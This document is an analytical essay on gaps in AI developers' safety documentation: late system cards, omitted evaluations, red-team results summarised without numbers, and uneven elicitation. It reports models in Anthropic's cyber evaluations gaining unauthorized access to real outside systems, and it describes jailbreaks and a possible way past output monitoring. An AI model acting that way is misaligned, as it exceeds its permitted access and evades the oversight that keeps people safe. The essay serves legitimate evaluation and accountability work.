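| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Late, then partial until June |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No technical safety report | Missing |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | July 17 to August 20, 2025 | Late |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | Six days late |
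| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12 to 17, 2026 | On time or a few days late |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | Apparently on time |

The table mostly covers releases that drew complaints, so it can't show how common late documentation is. The dates are also imperfect, since Google's list gives the date of each card's latest update and developers can put any date on their documents. Still, the delays at Google and xAI fell from weeks to days or less. Approaching legal deadlines may have contributed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached.

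Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest failure to meet the 2023 and 2024 pledges. Google had praised it as a leading model and already had results, but did not publish a report for three weeks. It is harder to say that OpenAI broke its pledge with GPT-4.1, because the pledge let OpenAI exclude models that were not at the frontier.

### Modes, minor updates and internal models

Some products are hard to classify because they are not quite new models. Deep Think is a stronger reasoning mode for Gemini, and the 2.5 version has its own document, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on August 1, 2025. xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, on the same day as Grok 4, but doesn't mention it in the Grok 4 card. Documentation is partial if customers can buy a stronger mode and the developer doesn't explain whether its tests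 covered that mode. xAI handles this better in the Grok 4.20 card by disclosing that it ran the dangerous capability evaluations only in single-agent mode, so readers can at least see that the multi-agent mode lacks them.

Minor updates don't each need a hundred-page document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* covers several models at once, and OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra with an addendum to an earlier card. A short document is adequate if the old results still apply and the developer explains why. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives a good reason for relying on tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which is that Flash is less capable and Pro had reached none of Google's capability thresholds.

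The same argument is weaker for the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) relies on results from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the new model beat 3.1 Pro on several benchmarks in the same card. It scored 76.2% against 70.3% on a terminal coding test and 57.9% against 43.0% on financial analysis, though it did worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Google says 3.5 Flash has no meaningful new abilities of the dangerous kinds. It ran extra cyberattack tests to support this, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold in that area. For biological weapons, the card provides the older model's results and Google's assurance that they apply to the new model.

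Repeated updates also spread documentation across several cards. For more on known limitations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, which refers them to the 3.5 Flash card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. Each referral is reasonable on its own, but someone who opens only the newest card gets a partial account.

Models that a company uses only internally fall outside both the White House pledge, which covers public releases, and the British legislators' definition of deployment. They can still be dangerous, because someone could steal one or it could sabotage the code that employees ask it to write. A risk report, which can cover unreleased models, suits them better than a system card, because there are no outside users for a card to inform. If the developer later releases the model, its card is due that day, but employees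 may already have relied on the model for months.

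## Evaluations left out of a published report

A system card that appears on time can still lack evaluations that readers would want. An omission is an evaluation or result that the developer leaves out without telling readers that it exists. A gap that the developer discloses is not an omission. For example, Google uses RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks that each take human engineers several hours, to measure how well its models do AI research. The Future of Life Institute records that Google left out two of the tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and explained that they need internet access, so readers know that the score covers only five.

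Omissions come in several kinds:

- A whole risk area may be missing. A card might have nothing on whether the model could manipulate people, for instance.
- A test may disappear between releases, so that the developer reports it for one model and doesn't mention it for the next.
- The results may cover only one version of the model, such as the version with safeguards.
- An outside evaluator may have found something that the developer keeps out of the card.

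When a report omits a test result, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld it or never ran the test. The developer could say which in one sentence. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described its usual range of evaluations, including uplift trials, and then listed the narrower set it had used on this model, which included no such trials. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has not mentioned a randomized uplift trial since the GPT-5 card. It may have run none since then, or run some and not published the results.

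### What nine developers cover

The summer 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index has the broadest comparison of coverage. The institute's staff reviewed the documents for one leading model from each of nine developers, using evidence available up to June 3, and recorded which dangerous capability evaluations they found in five risk areas.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
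|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under AI research | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, under misalignment |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score, not a risk assessment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
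| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The large gap between the top five rows and the rest is hard to dispute, but individual cells are less reliable. For example, the table has no manipulation entry for Meta, although the institute lists tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) among Meta's cyberattack evaluations. It also has no misalignment entry for Alibaba, although elsewhere in the index the institute praises Alibaba for disclosing "misalignment propensity" more transparently than its peers.

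A "yes" can also stand for different amounts of work. For cyberattacks, xAI reported two benchmarks, while OpenAI reported four kinds of internal test, plus evaluations by the security company Irregular and by American and British government testers. A "yes" may also cover only half of a risk area. The Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from late 2025, had an entry for Anthropic under biology and chemistry, but noted that the company had evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for biological risks. By Opus 4.7, Anthropic's expert red-teamers included nine biologists and two chemists.

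The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety practice, because companies control what they disclose. One remedy, which Mowshowitz proposed in a review of the GPT-5.5 card, is for every lab to run all the tests that any lab runs. Readers would then know which results ought to exist, so gaps would be much easier to interpret. But this would be expensive, and some of the tests would waste time, as the history of Anthropic's cyber evaluations shows.

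### Four cyber tests in Anthropic's cards

Cybench is a public set of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws. The Firefox 147 evaluation tests whether a model can turn crashes in that browser into control of the program. CyScenarioBench, which Irregular developed, measures whether a model can coordinate the successive stages of an attack.

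| Anthropic card | Cybench | CyberGym | Firefox 147 | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) | No | No | Yes | No |

The obvious reason for dropping Cybench is that recent models had solved nearly all of its puzzles. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the cyber chapter in an April 2026 card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% on its first try, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of them. (Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles because of limits in its testing setup.) Opus 4.7 then scored 96%, after Anthropic had experimented with reducing its hacking ability during training. By that point the company had acknowledged that its newest models had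 saturated nearly all capture-the-flag tests, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure improvement. CyberGym isn't a capture-the-flag test, so this doesn't obviously explain why it was dropped too.

In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic described CyScenarioBench as newly added. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, quotes the card's average solve rates on nine of the test's challenges: 3.3% for Sonnet 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore published a notable result about Mythos 5, which came out in June, in the card for a weaker model, where someone checking only the Mythos 5 card would not have known to look.

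The contents page of the September 1 card lists four cyber capability tests, but not CyScenarioBench. The test was apparently back three weeks later, since *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開* (三村, 2026) mentions it in an account of the cyber evaluations of Opus 5.5. Saturation can't explain the omission, because the best earlier score was 47%. Anthropic might not have had time to run the test on Mythos 5.1, or it might have run it and left out the score. We can't tell which from the contents page. Concealment would have achieved little, though, because Anthropic said in the same card that the model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released.

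### "All cyber evaluations we report"

Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 system card, published on September 22, that the model matches or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". Taken literally, this covers only the tests in the card, so it would still be true if Anthropic had run others and Opus 5.5 had done worse on all of them.

That doesn't mean there were ten others. A careful writer needs some limit of this kind, because nobody has run every possible cyber test. It also isn't clear which results would count as unfavorable. Leaving out a test on which Opus 5.5 did worse than Mythos 5.1 would make Opus 5.5 look more dangerous, which might suit a company selling security tools but not one trying to reassure regulators.

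Anthropic had used similar wording on September 1, when it wrote that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on "almost all cyber evaluations we report". The four tests it then named as examples are the same four that the contents page lists as capability evaluations. The exception may be among the chapter's other tests, such as those on secure coding, or in one part of the four. The word "almost" suggests that Anthropic checked for exceptions.

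Other qualifiers are ambiguous. In the June card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic promises to report four cyber evaluations "in more depth". The phrase could mean that Anthropic ran others and covers them in less depth, or only that the chapter is more detailed than the summary.

A qualifier deserves more suspicion when the claim is reassuring. Anthropic also writes that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection evaluation "we report". Here, leaving out a bad result would make the model look safer. The same summary contains plenty of bad news, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't do this. For example, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Still, readers could reasonably ask how many prompt injection evaluations Anthropic ran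 in total.

### Results with and without safeguards

Pre-mitigation results indicate how much a model could help an attacker if its safeguards failed, for example because someone tricked the model, retrained it or stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Post-mitigation results indicate how often the model helps an attacker while the safeguards are in place. A model that rarely helps with safeguards in place may lack the knowledge or may be refusing to share it.

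The research group FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from early 2025, that developers should publish safety evaluations from both before and after mitigations are applied. To illustrate, it tested four models on WMDP-Chem, a set of questions related to dangerous chemistry but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make, and measured how often the models complied.

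| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

FAR.AI set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it said were arbitrary, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. Someone who saw only the compliance rates would think o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were similarly safe. But o1 knew much more chemistry, so its safety depended on it continuing to refuse dangerous requests and on OpenAI keeping the weights secure. Judging by knowledge scores alone, a reader would group o1 with GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests.

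A significant weakness of the experiment is that FAR.AI had no access to pre-mitigation models. Its knowledge scores come from the released versions, and safety training might have lowered them. Answering chemistry questions is also a weak measure of the ability to make a weapon. The study still works as a proof of concept, which is how FAR.AI presented it, because the argument for publishing both numbers holds even if these scores are inaccurate.

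FAR.AI's survey of developers' reports found both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for o1. For Claude 3.5, Anthropic had reported results only for "low-refusal" versions, without defining the term, and for Gemini 1.5, Google had reported only post-mitigation results. Practice has improved since then. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as high without safeguards and as moderate or lower with them. Anthropic states throughout its September 1 card whether it tested Mythos 5.1 or the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.1. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had all tested versions with refusals reduced or safeguards removed, but its entry for Google mentions no such version.

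Reasoning modes can create the same problem. Google ran its cyberattack tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro both with and without Deep Think. The model reached Google's alert threshold but, contrary to what most people would expect, did significantly worse with Deep Think on. For the other four risk areas, the institute lists only tests with Deep Think. If the mode also lowers scores in biology, the biology results understate what the model can do without it.

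### Findings by outside evaluators

When a developer leaves out an outside evaluator's finding, readers may not even know that the evaluator was involved. The terms of access determine who can prevent that. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release. It was not paid, and it had ten business days of access for its capability tests. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR also stated what it had not assessed, including whether the model was aligned, so readers won't mistake its silence on alignment for approval.

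Anthropic had more power over METR's review of the misalignment section in its August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The disclosure is good evidence about this review but no evidence of how often developers use such vetoes, because readers never see the disclosure statement of a blocked review. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

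Another safeguard is to publish successive drafts. In May, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's changes. METR explained the differences in an appendix and recommended the original.

Often there is no public record of whether an evaluation was run. According to onyxdigital, Irregular published no assessment of Mythos 5, although that model had the highest of the four scores on Irregular's own benchmark. Outsiders can't tell whether Irregular assessed the model privately or not at all.

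A reviewer with access to a company's internal records can look for omissions directly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the August report misrepresented or left out anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the misalignment section largely faithful but one part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". In particular, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. An outsider with only the finished report would have struggled to find this problem, although a company's own model is not an independent auditor.

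### When a test saturates or breaks

Dropping a saturated test is usually reasonable. After two models in a row had solved every Cybench puzzle, readers would have learned almost nothing from another perfect score about which model was more dangerous. The developer should still publish the final score and explain why it is retiring the test, as Anthropic did with its DNA-screening test.

Retiring a saturated test is harder to justify when the score is itself a warning. Anthropic tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Readers can dispute that judgment because Anthropic published the score,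 which they would not have seen if the company had retired the test one system card earlier.

A broken test is a different case because its score may be worthless but the failure is still important. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cyber evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A developer could fairly discard the scores from such runs, but leaving out the break-ins would be much worse because they show how the models behaved when they could do real harm.

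Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic published nothing about the January incident for seven months, apparently because nobody there knew about it.

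### The corrected February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a more consequential gap of this kind. The company uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations and stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where paid contractors chat with models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that vetted these people could not have screened out even attackers seeking a known type of weapon. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the company's usual reviews missed the conversations.

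Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk as of February from "very low" to "low". The blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", though Anthropic disclosed the change in the report.

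To look for actual harm, Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse. The February verdict was still wrong about how exposed the company was, although the search found no sign that anyone had exploited the gap.

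If Anthropic didn't know about the gap in February, the report was not selective disclosure, because the company wasn't choosing among results it held. Nobody had planned to assess the platforms, so no planned test was dropped before publication. But a company that knew about the platforms and kept quiet could have published the same report. METR's review of the February report would not have revealed whether Anthropic knew, since it covered only the section on automated research.

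The classifiers began covering the platforms in April, which suggests that Anthropic knew about the problem by then, but the correction came in August. A few months is not long to investigate 133 million exchanges. Even so, anyone who relied on the February report in June was using a verdict that Anthropic may already have had reason to doubt.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was impressed by how much bad news Anthropic volunteered in August, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The disclosures make deliberate concealment less likely, but they can't rule out gaps that Anthropic hasn't found. The company wrote that discovering this gap had raised its estimate of the chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

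## Red-team findings summarized without numbers

A developer can also mention a test in its system card and leave out what the test found. This is easy with red-teaming, because the results are messy and a phrase like "no significant concerns" can be applied to almost any of them.

A developer might pay ten people to attack a model's safeguards for two weeks. They make 3,000 attempts and 12 work, the first after three hours. Experts rate two of the 12 as serious. The developer fixes nine of the weaknesses, including both serious ones, retests seven of those fixes, and knowingly leaves the other three weaknesses unfixed. It could honestly conclude that nothing significant remains. A second developer asks two employees to try 40 prompts one afternoon, and they find nothing. Both developers can publish that same conclusion, although the second has barely tested its model.

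### What a reader needs to know

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no agreed way of reporting these exercises. It proposed that every report should at least give the resources used, whether the exercise succeeded by goals set beforehand, what the developer fixed as a result, and any other evaluations of the same system. Otherwise, it warned, red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process". To judge a result, a reader needs a bit more detail:

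- who the testers were, what they were good at, and whether the developer employed or paid them
- how many people took part and for how long
- what access they had, such as the public product, a version with some safeguards off, or inside information about how the safeguards work
- how many attempts they made, and whether an attempt means one prompt or a whole conversation
- what counted as success, since getting a model to break a rule is much easier than getting something useful past every safeguard
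- how many distinct problems they found, how severe these were, and how soon the first one came
- what the developer fixed, and whether anyone attacked the fixed version.

According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), red teams in ordinary computer security are expected to demonstrate a weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, while the organization they attacked works with them on a fix. The same commitment is not yet evident in AI red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard templates for reporting flaws, partly because one flaw may affect several developers' models.

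Hours, testers and attempts measure effort. They sound reassuring in large quantities, but they describe how hard people looked and not what they found.

### The 5,000 hours behind GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers. It gives outcomes for individual campaigns but no overall outcome. Most of these outcomes are comparisons of GPT-5's reasoning model with an older model, o3, or counts of the jailbreaks testers found.

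| Testers | Stated effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25 people with defense, intelligence or law enforcement backgrounds | No hours given | Rated GPT-5 safer than o3 in 65% of comparisons |
| People with or studying for PhDs, on biological weapons | No hours given | Rated GPT-5 safer than o3 in 60% of comparisons |
| 19 biology PhDs | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of which gave practically useful information |
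| Two outside groups, on prompt injection | Two weeks | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours | Several partial weaknesses, and one possible way past the monitoring that made the answers much worse |
| Gray Swan, a testing company | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreaks (0.98%), of six types |
| Microsoft | Over 70 experts and almost a million conversations | "Qualitatively safer" than o3 in two of three areas |
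| UK AI Security Institute | No hours given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every safeguard |

This is far better than an effort figure alone. But OpenAI ties hours to outcomes only for the 19 biologists and FAR.AI, whose 460 hours are less than a tenth of the total. The comparisons with o3 are hard to interpret, because a model can win 65% of them and still often give dangerous help. Microsoft reports no success rate for its million conversations.

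Gray Swan's 0.98% figure measures how often testers got past the model itself, rather than the whole system. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the 277 jailbreaks, ten of each type, and found that a separate program monitoring the model's answers would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

The most serious finding, near the end of the card, is a jailbreak that evaded all of the safeguards. It was found by the UK institute, which had inside information about them. OpenAI writes that anyone developing the jailbreak in practice would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. It adds that the jailbreak "is being patched", but gives no result from a retest. OpenAI added a section to the card in April 2026, more than eight months after publication, but the sentence about the patch is still in the present tense. The company may have fixed the problem within days, but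 the card doesn't show whether it did.

### What "we found nothing" can support

Some exercises really do find nothing. How reassuring that is depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that would produce a run of failures this long only 5% of the time:

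*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 attempts, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper 95% bound on the success rate | Chance that someone with 100 tries succeeds, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A system can withstand 30 attacks and still have a weakness that a patient attacker would almost certainly find. Even 300 failed attacks are not very reassuring for a product with millions of users.

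The same formula applies to published results. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker got no working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Claude Fable 5.1 in 24 scenarios. Taken alone, that result is consistent with a success rate as high as about 12%. OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 jailbreaks found 58 genuine ones, none of which would have got past the monitor. That is consistent with a rate as high as about 5%, or roughly 11 of the 217 jailbreaks it didn't review. This second estimate is only approximate because OpenAI chose ten jailbreaks of each type instead of a random sample.

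### Attackers who learn

The formula fails when one attempt affects the next. This is common in practice, because a tester whose prompt fails will often change a few words and try again. If 300 attempts are ten ideas with 30 variations each, and the variations of an idea all work or all fail, the tester has in effect run only ten independent tests. The upper bound on the share of such ideas that work is then 26% rather than 1%.

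Attackers also improve. Someone may fail 300 times, work out why, and then succeed on nearly every later attempt, so the early failures are a poor guide to the later success rate. Attackers share discoveries too. OpenAI gave its 19 biologists a Slack channel where they could build on each other's work, which makes for a better attack but means their 46 reports aren't independent findings. OpenAI also gives an average of 8.2 hours per report, but this isn't the time to first success, and someone might have found the first jailbreak in twenty minutes.

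Dependence between attempts doesn't always make a null result weaker. A skilled tester who learns from every failure and still finds nothing after a week provides better evidence than a program that sends the same number of random prompts. But the formula doesn't measure how much better the evidence is.

One remedy is to count whole campaigns instead of prompts. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model, sees when the safeguards block it and changes its approach, so it makes sense to count each run rather than each call. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 relies on success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts. Those rates better indicate whether a persistent attacker eventually gets through, which is what a defender wants to know.

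### How two developers worded their results in 2026

Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, and it made the same statement about Opus 5.5 three weeks later. "Critical" is the top level of a draft scale that Anthropic published after redeploying Fable 5. The lower levels are High, Medium, Low and None, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Anthropic's statement would still be true if testers had found a dozen High jailbreaks.

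The scale adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on the last. Hired red-teamers are presumably trusted reporters, so a jailbreak might fall short of Critical because they found it. Anthropic can raise a rating above the calculated score but can't lower it. Counting how easily attackers could get the jailbreak is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes "no critical jailbreak" a weak summary of a red-team exercise.

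The body of the September 1 card is much more informative. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks, and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allowed the individual requests in all 11. In four of them, the testers got a working exploit by also using a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, but reports no run that checks this. The card gives enough detail here for a reader to dispute Anthropic's classification. It gives much less for 10a Labs, which sent over 6,700 prompts, reporting little more than that refusals were "consistently restrictive".

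OpenAI's wording varies from card to card. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) opens by describing the kinds of testing the company did. OpenAI's summary of the *GPT-5.6* card also reports the effort involved, equivalent to running one graphics processor for about 80 years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes with approval that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens with highlights that include bad news.

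| Model | Wording in the summary | Number given with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" | None |
| GPT-5.5 | "Targeted red-teaming" in cybersecurity and biology | Nearly 200 early-access partners |
| GPT-5.6 | Testing "more intensive than for any earlier release" | Over 700,000 processor hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
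| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | "Regressions in jailbreak resistance", followed by changes to what the models refuse | None |

None of these summaries includes a success rate. OpenAI published refusal rates for Astra in a separate post. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold drop, which quantifies the claim that Astra is "significantly more robust." These figures don't show how long a determined person would need to get past Astra, or whether OpenAI's other safeguards would stop the remaining 8.5%.

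### Which numbers survive the objection

Developers have a serious case for leaving numbers out. Red-teaming is exploratory, and testers follow promising leads, drop dull ones and change their goals halfway through, so their attempts aren't a sample from any defined population. The success rate then depends on when they stopped and how often they repeated a trick that worked. A developer that hires better attackers will also look worse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates by Microsoft researchers, makes the point about comparisons in its title.

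Similar attack success rates can come from very different tests, as two Gray Swan results show. In 2025, its testers tried to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5 and succeeded in 0.98% of attempts. In 2026, its automated attacker sent Fable 5.1 200 queries about cyberattacks, half of which could have had innocent purposes, and got useful information on two of them, or 1%. The nearly identical rates don't establish that the two models are equally robust.

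The objection that red-team attempts aren't a random sample applies to percentages, especially when they are used to compare developers, but not to counts. If testers found three serious problems, that is a fact about the model however the attempts were chosen, and so is the number still open at launch. The time to first success is also useful because it shows that someone with a given level of skill and access needed no longer than that. If testers found nothing, the hours they spent and the number of attempts they made show how hard they looked. Developers may have good reason to redact the details of a jailbreak, but they can publish these totals without revealing how any attack works.

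A rate is useful when testers choose the attacks and define success in advance, then run the same attacks on two versions of a model. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore informative, even though the 91.5% figure means little by itself. This is also the way to check whether a fix worked.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a good account in a few sentences, covering which configurations were tested, what the testers found, and whether the fix worked. The biosecurity group got access on October 26 and delivered its first findings on October 30. With the separate screening programs switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests related to evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the same test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

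## Stronger effort in capability claims than in danger tests

SecureBio also measured how much GPT-6.2 Astra knows about biology when its safeguards don't interfere. OpenAI gave SecureBio advice on how to get the model's best performance, though SecureBio chose its own methods. The advice mattered because a score on a dangerous capability evaluation depends partly on how hard the testers try.

Asymmetric elicitation means measuring a model's ordinary abilities under generous conditions and its dangerous abilities under weaker ones. For example, a developer might announce that its model solves 80% of a set of hard programming problems, counting the best of several attempts at the highest reasoning effort. Its system card might report that the model failed most of a set of hacking tasks, with one attempt per task at medium effort. Both results could be accurate, but readers would underestimate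 the danger, because a customer could also use the announced settings for hacking.

The term describes the settings a developer chooses, whatever the reason. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* cautions that launch claims can be exaggerated without deliberate deception, because performance is difficult to measure. For example, asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers, but it often worsened those of PaLM, an early Google model. Testers have to try different settings to find a model's best performance.

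### Settings that change a score

These settings matter most:

- Reasoning effort is how much a model thinks before answering. Public rankings often use the maximum. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), for instance, leading models compete at their top effort settings.
- The number of attempts matters if one success is enough to pass.
- Voting means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer.
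- Tools include web search, debuggers and the ability to run code.
- Scaffolding is software around the model that organizes its work. It may start subagents, which are extra copies of the model working in parallel.
- Limits on time, turns or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) can stop a run before the model finishes.
- Refusals lower a score if graders count them as wrong answers.

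It is hard to guess which limits matter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, which OpenAI attributes in a footnote to a 300-turn limit. At similar settings, Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's score in the table and a little over three times the one in the footnote. On another test, ExploitGym, OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit and found little effect.

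Refusals can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports a 60-question test of practical knowledge about making biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%.

| How graders treat refusals | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 63.3% |
| Leave those questions out | 86.4% |
| As correct answers | 90.0% |

OpenAI published the first and last figures. They correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the 16 gives the middle figure, 38 out of 44. OpenAI based its judgment on the 90% figure. SecureBio leaves out refused questions in its own tests.

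### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one works is about 89%. For a success rate of *p* and *n* attempts, the formula is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
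| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

The relevant figure depends on whether the user can recognize a success and how much harm a failure would do. On a programming benchmark, the ten-attempt figure is reasonable if automatic tests can pick out the version that works. The one-attempt figure is better for legal advice to a client who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

The same applies to threats. Someone developing an exploit on their own computer can see whether it works and easily try again, so 89% is the relevant figure. On a live network, the first failure might alert the defenders. A novice with ten laboratory protocols might need weeks to find out that one is wrong, so 20% is closer to the actual risk.

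People who can't recognize the right answer can still use voting, but it doesn't always help. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent answers is right 75% of the time. If the model is right only 20% of the time, the vote is right about 1% of the time.

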